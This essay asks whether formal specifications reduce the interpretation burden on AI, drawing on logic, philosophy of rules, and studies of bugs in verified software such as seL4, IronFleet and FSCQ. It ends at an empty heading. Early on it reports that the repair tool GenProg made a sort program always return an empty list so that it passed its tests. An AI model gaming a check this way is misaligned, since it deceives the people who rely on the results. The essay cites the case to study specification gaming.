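# Does writing goals in formal languages reduce the interpretation burden on AI?

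## What is a formal specification, and what does interpreting one involve?

A formal specification states what a system must do in a formal language, which is a notation with exact rules for which strings of symbols are well formed and what each one means. Programming languages and symbolic logic are familiar examples of formal languages. The practice of writing formal specifications comes from software engineering. *Formal Specification* (van Lamsweerde, 2000) traces it to the late 1940s, when Alan Turing observed that programs are easier to reason about if the programmer notes which properties hold at particular points. In the late 1960s, Robert Floyd, C. A. R. Hoare and Peter Naur proposed ways to prove that a program has the properties noted.

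People who have to give goals to AI systems are now drawn to formal specifications too, written either as logical conditions or as a formula that scores the system's behaviour. An instruction in ordinary English works only if its reader can work out from the words what the writer wanted done, and the judgement this takes is the interpretation burden. A formula is appealing because an outcome either satisfies it or does not, and software can often check which. But interpreting a text involves several tasks, and a formal language helps with some of them far more than others.

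### Syntax, semantics and proof

A formal language, in van Lamsweerde's account, has three components. The syntax is its grammar. In arithmetic notation, "3 + 1 = 5" is grammatical but "3 + = 4" is not. The semantics is the set of rules that give each grammatical string a meaning, and under those rules "3 + 1 = 5" is false. The proof theory is the set of rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Software can apply these rules because they depend only on the form of the symbols.

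Wing (1990), in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods*, defines a specification language as a set Syn of well-formed sentences, a set Sem of objects the sentences could be about, and a relation Sat that fixes which objects satisfy which sentences. Where the objects are programs, a program p that satisfies a specification s is an implementation of s, and "p is correct with respect to s" means only that Sat(s, p) holds. Wing calls a specification unambiguous if Sat assigns it exactly one set of satisfying objects. That set may still contain many programs, including some that the specification's author would have rejected on seeing them.

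A specification leaves open how a program does the job. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) gives the example of a milk delivery round. The specification requires one delivery to each shop by the shortest total route, and the program has to work out the turns. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. Testing tries a program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input the specification covers. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), is software that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

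Temporal logic adds operators for time, chiefly "always" (the condition holds now and at every later moment) and "eventually" (it holds now or at some later moment). An engineer can combine them to require that "always, if a passenger calls the lift, it eventually comes". This sets no deadline, so a lift that took a week to come would satisfy it.

### Sorting a list

A first attempt at specifying "sort this list" might require each item in the output to be no greater than the next. In symbols, if the output is y₁, …, yₙ, then yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no neighbouring items that could be out of order. *Sorting algorithms*, a worked lesson in Coq, includes such a program, called fake_sort, and the proof that its output is sorted takes one line.

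This has happened outside the classroom. GenProg is a tool that evolves repairs to faulty code, favouring the variants that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a buggy sorting program, using tests that measured whether the output was in order. Its repair made the program always return an empty list, which the tests counted as in order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection, describes the case.

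The usual remedy is to require also that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with every value occurring exactly as often as before. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook Software Foundations, defines a correct sorting function as one that meets both conditions. *Specifications in Practice*, a course unit in Lean, proves that one simple algorithm meets them for every list of natural numbers. For such lists, the two conditions determine the output completely, because each list has exactly one rearrangement in ascending order.

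Names are harder, because somebody first has to decide what ≤ means for them. Unicode's standard for sorting text gives examples of how customs differ. Swedish puts ö after z and German puts it before, so Öberg comes after Zorn in a Swedish directory but before it in a German one. Even within German, dictionaries put "of" before "öf", while phone books put "öf" first. A program can meet both conditions under any of these orders.

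The specification also leaves the order of ties open. If the program compares customer records by surname only, two customers called Andersson may appear in either order. The records may have been entered by date, and the user may have expected the Anderssons to stay in that order, but the specification doesn't require it. Sorting may also have been the wrong thing to ask for. If the list is a clinic's waiting list and the receptionist wanted to see whom to call next, an alphabetical list doesn't help, even if it is provably correct, and adding conditions to the definition of "sorted" wouldn't fix that.

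### Four places where someone has to interpret

The translation step goes from what someone wants to a formal text meant to express it. The missing rearrangement condition and the receptionist's request were both failures at this step. Specifications, as van Lamsweerde puts it, are "never formal in the first place", because someone has to work out the properties in natural language before anyone can write them in symbols.

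Smith shows how hard the step can be with a program that factors a number C. The specification asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. For 14, the author expects 2 and 7 but gets 1 and 14. Ruling out 1 still allows −1 and −14. In both cases, the program could be proved to meet its specification and still return factors the author didn't want. Smith argues that such a proof establishes only that two formal descriptions are compatible, and he wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) began their paper on program verification with the logician J. Barkley Rosser's question of how someone who replaces a vague intuition with a precise definition intends to show that the two are the same. No proof can show this, because the intuition is not a formal object.

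The semantics of a formal language clearly makes a text easier to interpret once it is written. "Delete files and folders older than a year" leaves it unclear whether the age limit covers the files. In a formal grammar, the writer has to choose. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from programming. Told to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person would return [1, 2, 3, 4] and another [1, 3, 4]. Two lines of code can specify which result is wanted, and software can then check any output against them. Two formal texts can also be proved equivalent, which is impossible for two paragraphs of English. *Software Foundations* defines "sorted" once by neighbouring items and once by any two positions in the list, and has an exercise in which students prove in Coq that the definitions are equivalent.

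People can misread a formal specification even when its meaning is fixed. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, without repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". Automated testing then showed that an empty list satisfies it, because it didn't require the result to include every shared element.

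Grounding is the link between the symbols in a formal text and the things in the world they stand for. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) asks engineers to write down each link as a "designation", a rule in ordinary language for recognising the thing. Mother(x, y) might stand for "x is the mother of y", but that leaves unclear whether stepmothers count. "Natural mother" leaves surrogacy unclear. "Genetic mother" is clearer, though Jackson could imagine a technology that would make even that ambiguous. For an airline's software, he advises using take-offs and landings as basic terms instead of "flight", because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight. Van Lamsweerde points out that the rules have to stay informal, because formal ones would bring in new symbols that needed rules of their own. Philosophers have taken this regress much further.

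Jackson writes the dependence on the world as E, S ⊢ R. R is the requirement, a condition on the world that the customer wants. S is the specification, which concerns only events and states that the machine shares with its surroundings. E is a set of assertions about how those surroundings behave, and ⊢ means that R follows from E and S together. A lift controller can satisfy S by cutting the motor at the specified point, but the car will still miss the floor if E is wrong about how far the car coasts. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant happened partly because a panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator tracked the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson thinks this mistake was easy to make because nobody had written a clear designation for "shut".

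Some terms cause very little of this trouble. People may argue over whether one car hit another, but not over whether someone hit a key on a keyboard, because engineers designed the keyboard to register clearly whether a key has been pressed.

An unforeseen case is a situation the author did not consider, in which the letter and the purpose of a text may conflict. The two Anderssons are a small example, if nobody thought about ties. Smith gives a large one. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large contingent of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the warning, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. Smith sees no reason to think that a formal specification and a proof would have exposed the problem,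 because both would have relied on the same model of the world, which left out the moon.

In Wing's account of assumptions, a specification has the form Environment ⇒ System, meaning that if the environment is as assumed, the system behaves as specified. When the assumption fails, the implication is true whatever the system does, so the specification permits any behaviour. English instructions also fail to cover some cases, but they usually have a reader who can notice the gap.

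That reader supplies charitable interpretation, which means reading a text as the author most plausibly and reasonably meant it, even if that departs from the literal wording. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that specifies the temperature, power, price and volume. A cold plastic bag might meet these terms, and so might a machine that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. Both parties to a real contract rely on common sense to exclude such things. Armies go further and punish a soldier who murders civilians, even on strict orders. Programs in 1985 had no common sense. Today's language models have a good deal, but they interpret ambiguous requests using patterns in their training data, as Lahiri says of the duplicates, and the user may have meant something else.

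### Two rival answers

Nobody seriously disputes that a formal language removes grammatical ambiguity and allows mechanical checking. The disagreement is over translation, grounding and unforeseen cases.

One answer is that formal goals remove most of the burden, because the hard thinking happens before the system runs, in a text that other people can inspect, and any number of machines can then apply the result without judgement. Writing the text also improves the thinking. Van Lamsweerde reports wide experience of formalisation exposing serious problems in the informal original. In *Sorting algorithms*, for example, the proof that inserting an item keeps a list in order cannot be completed without assuming that any two items are comparable, which few people who ask for a sorted list have considered. A specification can also be useful without being perfect. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal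 Verification Part 3* grants that engineers may verify the wrong things but still holds that verifying the key parts of a system dramatically lowers error rates. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does verification for clients, lists the success stories as compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems).

The rival answer is that the burden moves to whoever writes the formula and whoever applies it. Galois's experience also supports this. When its staff ask clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour, a typical reply is that the client hasn't thought about that situation. The company spent several years writing a formal specification of the PDF document format, and by its own account the result neither matches what real PDF readers do nor captures what they ought to do. On this view compilers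 are a special case, because their designers and users already broadly agree on what they should do. Lahiri is much more hopeful about formal specifications in general, but he concedes that only the user can finally judge whether one is right.

The disagreement is partly about whether to count only the machine's interpreting or the person's as well. If a person spends a week settling what ≤ means for a list of names, the machine has less to interpret, even though the total amount of interpreting may have gone up. Someone who distrusts the machine's judgement could reasonably prefer this. It works less well when the machine would have understood the purpose better than the author expressed it, because a machine that keeps to the formula will repeat the author's mistake.

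## Can a rule or formula fix its own meaning?

The semantics of a formal language is a set of rules, and these rules are also texts that someone or something has to apply. Jackson's attempts to define "mother" repeatedly used words that were themselves unclear, and several philosophers have argued that the same problem affects all texts, including the laws of logic and the sign for addition. If their arguments hold in the strongest form, a formula is as open to interpretation as the English sentence it replaces.

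### Rules for applying rules

The oldest of these arguments is a comic dialogue of 1895 by the author of *Alice in Wonderland*, Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a small piece of Euclid:

- (A) Two things that equal a third thing equal each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle both equal a third thing.
- (Z) The two sides equal each other.

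The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that, if they are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to grant this and writes it in his notebook as C. The Tortoise grants C and still doubts Z. Achilles replies that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, so the Tortoise has him write that down as D, then raises the same doubt again. Months later they are still adding steps, and the Tortoise counts one thousand and one.

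Philosophers now treat Carroll's dialogue as a classic, though nobody published a reply in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi (2017) in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* gives the usual moral, that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. An axiom is a sentence, while a rule of inference permits a step: given "P" and "if P then Q", one may write "Q". The Tortoise keeps turning the rule into another sentence on the list, but adding sentences doesn't carry out the step. A proof assistant escapes this regress because part of it is a running program that does carry out the step, which a printout of the same program could not do.

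Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a teacher training a willing pupil to write out the series 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The pupil does well up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he is going on in the same way. Perhaps he understood "add 2" as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Every example he has seen fits both readings, and any further explanation from the teacher will consist of more words and examples.

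Saul Kripke sharpened this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer should be 5, because what you meant by "plus" all along was a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

Every sum you have ever done agrees with both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus. You might say that you learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. The sceptic replies that by "count" you may have meant something that also changes at 57. You might instead say that you were disposed to answer 125 even before anyone asked. But people are also disposed to forget to carry, and some numbers are too long for anyone to take in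 in a lifetime. Your dispositions also only show what you would answer, and the sceptic wanted to know which answer is correct.

Formal notation does not resolve the doubt that Kripke's sceptic raises. Mathematicians define addition with two equations, x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1, which hold for all numbers x and y. The sceptic can still ask what shows that you meant "all" to cover every number, and not just the numbers you had dealt with so far. Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, and many Wittgenstein scholars reject his reading, but philosophers have continued to discuss the argument.

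### Numbers that nobody meant

Hilary Putnam's version comes from mathematical logic, where a model of a set of sentences is a collection of objects, plus a choice of what each symbol stands for, that makes all the sentences true. An unintended model makes them true with objects the author never had in mind.

Even ordinary arithmetic has unintended models. Take any list of axioms that are true of the counting numbers, written in first-order logic, the standard kind, in which "for all x" ranges over individual numbers and not over collections of them. Add a new name, c, and an endless series of sentences: c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. The enlarged list is consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would be finite and could use only finitely many of the new sentences, say those up to c > 1,000,000, which are all true if c is 1,000,001. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent first-order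 theory has a model, so the enlarged list has one, in which every original axiom holds and c is a "number" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. Adding more first-order axioms that are true of the counting numbers won't exclude such models, since the same argument works for the longer list. *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general result that a first-order theory containing arithmetic does not determine its models "up to isomorphism", which means they can differ by more than a relabelling of their objects.

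The extra numbers can change what a specification means. In some of these models, the sentence "this program eventually stops" is true of a program that in fact runs for ever, because the step at which it "stops" is one of the extra numbers, which come after all the ordinary ones. Stronger logics that range over collections of numbers exclude such models, but only if "all collections" has its intended meaning, and a sceptic will ask what fixes that meaning.

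In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) extended a similar puzzle about sets, which the logician Thoralf Skolem had pointed out in 1922, to the whole of science. A perfect scientific theory would agree with every observation anyone could make, and because it would be consistent, it would have models. In any one of these models, we could replace each object that plays the part of an observable thing with the actual thing. The result would satisfy the theory and match all the observations, yet its unobservable parts might be nothing like what scientists meant by "electron". If only theory and observation fix what words refer to, nothing makes this model the wrong one. Putnam thought psychologists who treat the brain as a computer with an internal language faced the same problem. If understanding that language is just running a program, and the program deals only with what is inside the machine,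 it is hard to see how the language's symbols come to stand for anything outside.

PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains that Putnam used the argument to show that metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory might be false of the world, leads to absurdity. He did not conclude that words refer to nothing in particular. His own answer was that people understand a statement by knowing what would verify it.

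### How anyone understands a speaker

If words and past usage leave so much open, it is odd that people understand each other so well. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". That could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing can't settle which, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at an undetached part of one. The linguist has to bring assumptions, including the principle of charity, which says that if a translation has the speakers agreeing to something absurd, such as "it is raining and it is not raining", the translation is more likely to be wrong than the speakers.

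In essays of the 1970s, Donald Davidson extended the principle from logic and obvious facts to a speaker's beliefs in general. An interpreter can observe that someone holds a sentence true, but that depends on both what the person takes the sentence to mean and what they believe, so the observation alone doesn't establish either. Davidson proposed assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, by the interpreter's standards, and working out the meanings from there. He gave the example of a companion who watches a ketch sail by and admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. If your companion has good eyes and a clear view, he probably sees the boat correctly and uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch.

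Davidson held that interpreters must use the principle of charity, writing that "charity is forced on us." Without it, an interpreter could pair any utterance with any meaning by crediting the speaker with strange enough beliefs.

A charitable reader of instructions similarly considers what the writer wants, and treats an odd literal meaning as a sign of careless wording. Verification tools don't do this. A colleague asked to factor 14 would assume that nobody wants the answer "1 and 14", but the proof in Smith's example used no assumptions about the person who wrote the formula.

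### Programs, models and the moon

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* applies these worries to engineering. Smith uses "model" to mean a simplified picture of a situation, not a model in the logician's sense. An example is a drug-dosing system's assumption that a patient absorbs a drug in proportion to body weight. Programmers write both the program and the specification in terms of such a picture. A proof of correctness relates the program to the specification, and model theory, the branch of logic, relates both to the picture. Smith writes that "we have no theory" of the remaining relation, between the picture and the world.

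Smith accepts that models have to leave things out, since nobody could think with them otherwise. But a computer that relies on a model acts on the actual world, including everything the model omitted. Some traffic lights change when a detector under the road senses metal, and cyclists wait at them because a bicycle has too little iron to trigger the detector. Smith once saw a light turn green for the cross traffic while a tractor was still halfway across the junction, because the timing assumed faster vehicles. A simulation built from the same model won't catch such errors.

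The moonrise alarm at Thule was a failure of this kind, and people outside the program had to discover it. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* reports that the Canadian air marshal in command took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. Smith reports that even then, an attempt to override the fault failed at first because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) allowed that people can prove things about an algorithm, because it is a logical structure. But he argued that a program running on a machine is a physical cause, and people learn how physical causes behave from experience, which is fallible. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

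Ten researchers, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, replied in a letter to the *Communications of the ACM*, the computing magazine that had printed the article. *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart et al., 1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that anyone in their field promised absolute guarantees. Fetzer responded that C. A. R. Hoare had promised exactly that, and called the signatories "The Gang of Ten". The editor stood by the article, which had been read by four reviewers and revised four times.

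*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989), a survey of the dispute, describes a calmer reply, a letter by William Bevier and two colleagues. They granted that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but thought the difference too small to matter. They compared verification to physics, which also uses mathematics to make accurate predictions. Barwise largely agreed. He argued that verification is applied mathematics, and that if the gap between mathematics and matter ruled it out, the same gap would rule out calculating orbits. He thought engineers' models of computers were better than most models because people had designed the computers. He was far less comfortable about modelling a computer's surroundings. He wrote that modelling the solar system "is a piece of cake" compared with modelling a system's users, which a full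 proof that the system does its job would require, including their beliefs and how quickly they can work a mouse.

The argument itself raised a small problem of interpretation. Barwise had quoted Hoare as saying that one can deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out that the quotation omitted the words "in any given environment". Barwise restored them but observed that they did not settle the claim's meaning, because computer scientists use "environment" for both a machine's physical surroundings and a certain kind of mathematical object.

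In *Limiting Program Verification*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (1996) replies to Smith by denying that every specification rests on a simplified picture. Some systems compute purely mathematical functions, such as the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, and for those the requirement itself can be shown to be right. Hardware may fail, but one can allow for that by proving "either the hardware is faulty or the answer is correct". Ladkin also uses an objection of Bishop Berkeley's against Smith. If people could know the world only through models, they could never compare a model with the world, and so could never learn that a model was bad. In *Fetzer*, a mailing-list post about the Fetzer affair, Ladkin (2019) refutes the literal claim that verification is impossible by pointing out that every program provably meets a specification that is true whatever happens.

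These replies succeed against "never", but they don't help much with the radar case. Ladkin himself calls requirements "the logical weak point", and lists the missile-warning system among the cases in which nobody can establish precisely that a system does what its users intend. Leveson, who had signed the letter against Fetzer, later used nearly the same phrase as Smith. She wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", in a column that egdaylight quotes on the website Dijkstra's Cry.

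### What stops the regress

Wittgenstein held that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", so he did not think his pupil showed that rules are empty. People follow signposts because they were trained in the custom of following them, and they don't first consult a theory of what arrows mean. The philosopher Peter Winch drew the same lesson from Carroll, writing that learning to infer "is learning to do something" (quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*). On Kripke's similar account, no private fact makes it true that you meant plus, but other people count you as meaning plus if your answers agree with theirs, and correct you if you say 5.

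Shared practice works very well for addition, because almost everyone with some schooling gives the same answer to a new sum. It helps less when people face an unfamiliar kind of case or were not trained in the same way. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this problem the "open texture" of rules. For example, no custom had settled whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight until someone needed an answer.

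David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, proposed that the world helps fix what words refer to. Most ways of grouping objects are arbitrary, and only a few follow real similarities and differences. Other things being equal, Lewis held, words refer to the less arbitrary groupings. One of his poor candidates is an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. One can refer to it, as he had just done, but it takes effort. Most of Putnam's unintended models assign words to far more arbitrary groupings than that, so Lewis's proposal rules them out. It also favors plus over quus, a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

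Putnam usually responded that such proposals are "just more theory", further sentences that an unintended model can also make true. Lewis thought this confused his condition with a sentence stating it. The condition is that an interpretation must actually assign words to natural groupings, and an unintended model can make the sentence "words refer to natural groupings" true without doing so. He admitted that a sceptic can still win the debate by challenging the words used in any answer, as Carroll's Tortoise does, but a sceptic who wins this way can still be wrong.

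Natural groupings help fix the meanings of "silver" and "plus". But I doubt anyone would look to nature for the order of names in a German phone book. That order is quite arbitrary, and a person can still want it.

Kripke argued that running a rule on a machine does not fix the rule's meaning. A compiler does settle what a program does, leaving aside disputes over what the programming language itself means, because it translates the program into instructions that a processor carries out without further interpretation. But a machine may jam or burn out, and people can call one result an answer and another a malfunction only by reference to what its designer intended.

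In the programming language Java, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 with the ordinary integer type gives −2,147,483,648, because the type has room for only 32 binary digits and the sum wraps round to the other end of the range. The language's definition requires this result, so it is not a malfunction. Much like quus, the function agrees with addition up to a certain size and then departs from it. We can tell from the compiler and the processor which function the program computes, but the programmer may have meant a different one, since most people who type a plus sign mean addition.

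### Which claim bears on goals for AI

The sceptical claim in these arguments is that nothing ever fixes what a text means. The practical claim is that things outside the text fix its meaning, such as how people are trained, how machines are built, and perhaps how the world divides into kinds. Wittgenstein, Lewis and the programmer could all accept the practical claim, though they disagree about which of these things fixes the meaning.

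Only the practical claim helps in choosing between a formula and an English instruction for an AI system. The sceptical claim applies equally to both, so it gives no reason to prefer either. An engineer who finds that a calculator returns 5 for 68 + 57 should repair it whether or not the sceptical claim is true.

In practice, outside support for a symbol's meaning is much stronger for some symbols than for others. Schools teach and processors implement nearly the same meaning of "+" and "≤" for whole numbers everywhere. For "missile", the Thule system had a radar and a model that left out the moon, so officers had to judge whether what it detected was a missile. A formula can specify exactly how to weigh "harm" against "cost" and still depend on a sensor, a trained classifier or a person to decide which events are harms. An English instruction depends on its reader in the same way. If the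 reader knows how people use the words and knows something about the person giving the instruction, the English may leave less open in practice than a formula whose main term depends on a crude detector.

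## What goes wrong in software that has been proved correct?

There were very few verified programs when Smith, Fetzer and Barwise argued about verification in the 1980s. Engineers have since verified an operating-system kernel, compilers, file systems and cryptographic libraries. Other people have searched this software for bugs, and most of the searches found some. The locations of the bugs show which judgements a proof replaces and which people still have to make.

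### What a verification theorem assumes

Software can check a proof that a program meets its specification, but people have to check the proof's assumptions. Engineers use the term trusted computing base for everything that has to be right before anyone can rely on the proof. It includes the specification, the unverified code around the verified part, the tools that check the proof and compile the program, and the hardware.

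seL4 is a microkernel that can run critical programs safely beside untrusted ones on the same machine. When its developers published the first proof, Klein (2009) gave the assumptions in one sentence: the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the management of caches and the hardware all had to be correct. On some types of processor the developers have since removed the compiler from the list, because automatic tools now verify its output. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what remains, including:

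- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors), mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a proper starting state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can escape. The developers know that this is false, since the model leaves out timing.

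The developers also acknowledge a gap in the proof concerning virtual memory, the mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's data. Virtual memory can affect how the kernel reads its own memory, so they proved a set of conditions that should prevent problems. The proof does not establish that this set is complete, and on this point they write, "you have to trust us".

The developers don't regard the list as a weakness, because it reduces what a reviewer has to examine from the many thousands of lines of code in an ordinary kernel to a few small, specific pieces. That seems right, but the list covers only the ways the theorem could fail to apply. Elsewhere on the seL4 site, the developers also warn that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture.

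### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system spreads its work over several servers, which have to stay in agreement while some crash and the network loses or repeats messages. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to get right. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet implements MultiPaxos and Verdi implements Raft, both protocols that make a group of servers behave like one reliable server. Chapar is a data store with a weaker guarantee, causal consistency, which means nobody should see an effect without being able to see its cause.

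The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, and hypothesized what might be missing. They then tested the systems with a tool that repeated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and produced spurious errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also checked for bugs already known from unverified systems. They searched for more than eight months, deliberately looking for protocol errors as well, and found 16 bugs, none of them in a protocol.

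| Location | Bugs | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface code | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one | A crash between the two steps lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the same request to take effect twice | A faulty server could pass verification |
| Tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool overlooked a message that the prover had crashed | Any program could pass verification |

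The interface code, or "shim layer", connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. Most of its bugs came from false assumptions about the operating system or the network. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat packets. In one test, a repeated packet restored an old value, so a client could read the reply to a request but not the request itself. Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang.

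One of the nine is harder to classify because the code that failed came from verified source. A function in Verdi ran out of stack, the memory a program uses to keep track of unfinished calls, when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use.

The tool bugs were potentially worse. IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed when it started. The verifier then printed an error count, followed by a notice of the crash. The build tool read only the first message, treated zero errors as success and compiled the program. It would have approved even a program that asserted something plainly false.

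### A disagreement about "linearizable"

A specification bug is a fault in the specification itself, so a system correctly proved to meet that specification inherits the fault. The one in IronFleet concerned linearizability, which means that clients get the same answers they would get if a single server handled their requests one at a time.

Suppose a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, and the reply gets lost. The client can't tell whether the request arrived, so it sends it again. A well-built server recognises the repeated request by its sequence number and doesn't add 1 again. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines of code, and the server still passed verification. They then combined the specification with that of IronFleet's example counter and used the same verifier to prove that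 the two together allowed a single request to leave the counter at any value.

IronFleet's developers confirmed all this but did not accept that it was a bug. They already knew that the specification did not guarantee that each request would be handled exactly once. As they understood linearizability, it did not include this guarantee, and an application could filter out repeats itself. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect the guarantee, and admitted that its absence had not been obvious to them at first. Both sides agreed about what the specification permitted but disagreed about what people who ask for a linearizable system want. In response, the developers added an English comment to the source code explaining that the specification does not cover exactly-once handling. Researchers have since built tools, such as IronSpec, to catch omissions like this one.

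Chapar's specification bug was simpler. In a sample photo-sharing program, an assertion should have checked that anyone who could see the post "Uploaded" could also see the photo. Instead, it checked that the post was not empty. The program had already established that one line earlier, so the assertion could never fail.

### Two readings of the result

The findings can be read in favour of verification, partly because protocol bugs still occur in unverified systems, even though programmers have studied such protocols for decades. Fonseca and colleagues also examined a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found that 12 of the 555 bugs were in protocols. They warn against comparing the totals for verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones have far more features and users. But a verified component can fail in a property it was proved to have only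 if the programmer makes a mistake and a fault in the specification or the verifier hides it, which should be rare. The bugs the researchers found in the verified systems were in interface components that are typically a few hundred lines long, so testers know where to look. The researchers wrote tests for these components that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The findings look less favourable from the user's point of view, since a customer can lose data even when the protocol is correct. The study also covered only three systems, and finding no protocol bugs doesn't prove that there are none. The protocols may have been unusually easy to specify, because MultiPaxos and Raft come from published papers that many people have studied, and their ideas are widely understood. There was no such shared understanding of exactly-once handling, and its specification had problems.

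Both readings fit the evidence, because one is about the verified component and the other is about the whole system. Buyers of a "verified" product need to know which one the seller means.

### The wifi handshake and the file system

When a phone joins a protected wifi network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. The designers introduced this handshake in 2003, and in 2005 other researchers published a proof that it was secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the handshake with an attack known as KRACK, which Vanhoef explains in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*.

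The phone installs the key when it receives the third message, and confirms this with the fourth. If the confirmation doesn't arrive, the access point sends the third message again, since radio messages often get lost. The phone then installs the same key a second time, which resets a counter that it uses to encrypt each packet. The encryption is secure only if no counter value is used twice with the same key. An attacker who sits between the two devices and blocks the fourth message can therefore make the phone reuse counter values, and can then decrypt its traffic.

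Both properties proved in 2005 still held during the attack. The key stayed secret, and each device could be sure of the other's identity. The proof did not model when a device installs the key. The encryption method had its own security proof, which assumed that counter values would not repeat, but nobody had proved that the handshake would ensure this.

Some devices escaped this version of the attack because their makers had not followed the standard. Windows and iOS rejected a repeated third message, although the standard required them to accept it (both were still vulnerable to an attack on a related handshake). Linux and Android did worse than most. The standard suggests clearing the key from memory after installing it, and a common Linux wifi program apparently implemented this suggestion and then installed an all-zero key the second time. A year later, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018),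 in *Release the Kraken*, reported further ways to force a reinstallation, concluded that preventing it was harder than expected, and recommended more formal modelling. Other researchers then built a model in which an attacker can exploit repeated counter values. The model reproduced the attacks and the researchers used it to prove that certain fixes work, which showed that formal modelling could handle the problem once someone thought to include it.

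The file system FSCQ failed for a different reason. Programs usually hold recent changes in memory, where a power cut would destroy them, so they call a function such as fdatasync when they need data to be safe on disk. *Certifying a Crash-safe File System* (Chen, 2016) states that FSCQ's specification includes fdatasync. FSCQ's theorems prove that it recovers from any sequence of crashes without losing data, which is roughly what a user would ask for.

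Mohan, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing*, tested the verified file system FSCQ by simulating power cuts. They ran 300 short workloads, each built around a single file operation, and checked after each simulated crash whether the saved data was still there. In one case FSCQ had lost data despite a call to fdatasync. The specification was correct on this point, but there was a bug in an optimisation in the unverified code that connects FSCQ's Haskell program to the C code around it. The developers acknowledged the bug and fixed it. The researchers also found ten new bugs in two widely used unverified file systems, though they tested those much more heavily.

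### What the word "proof" promised

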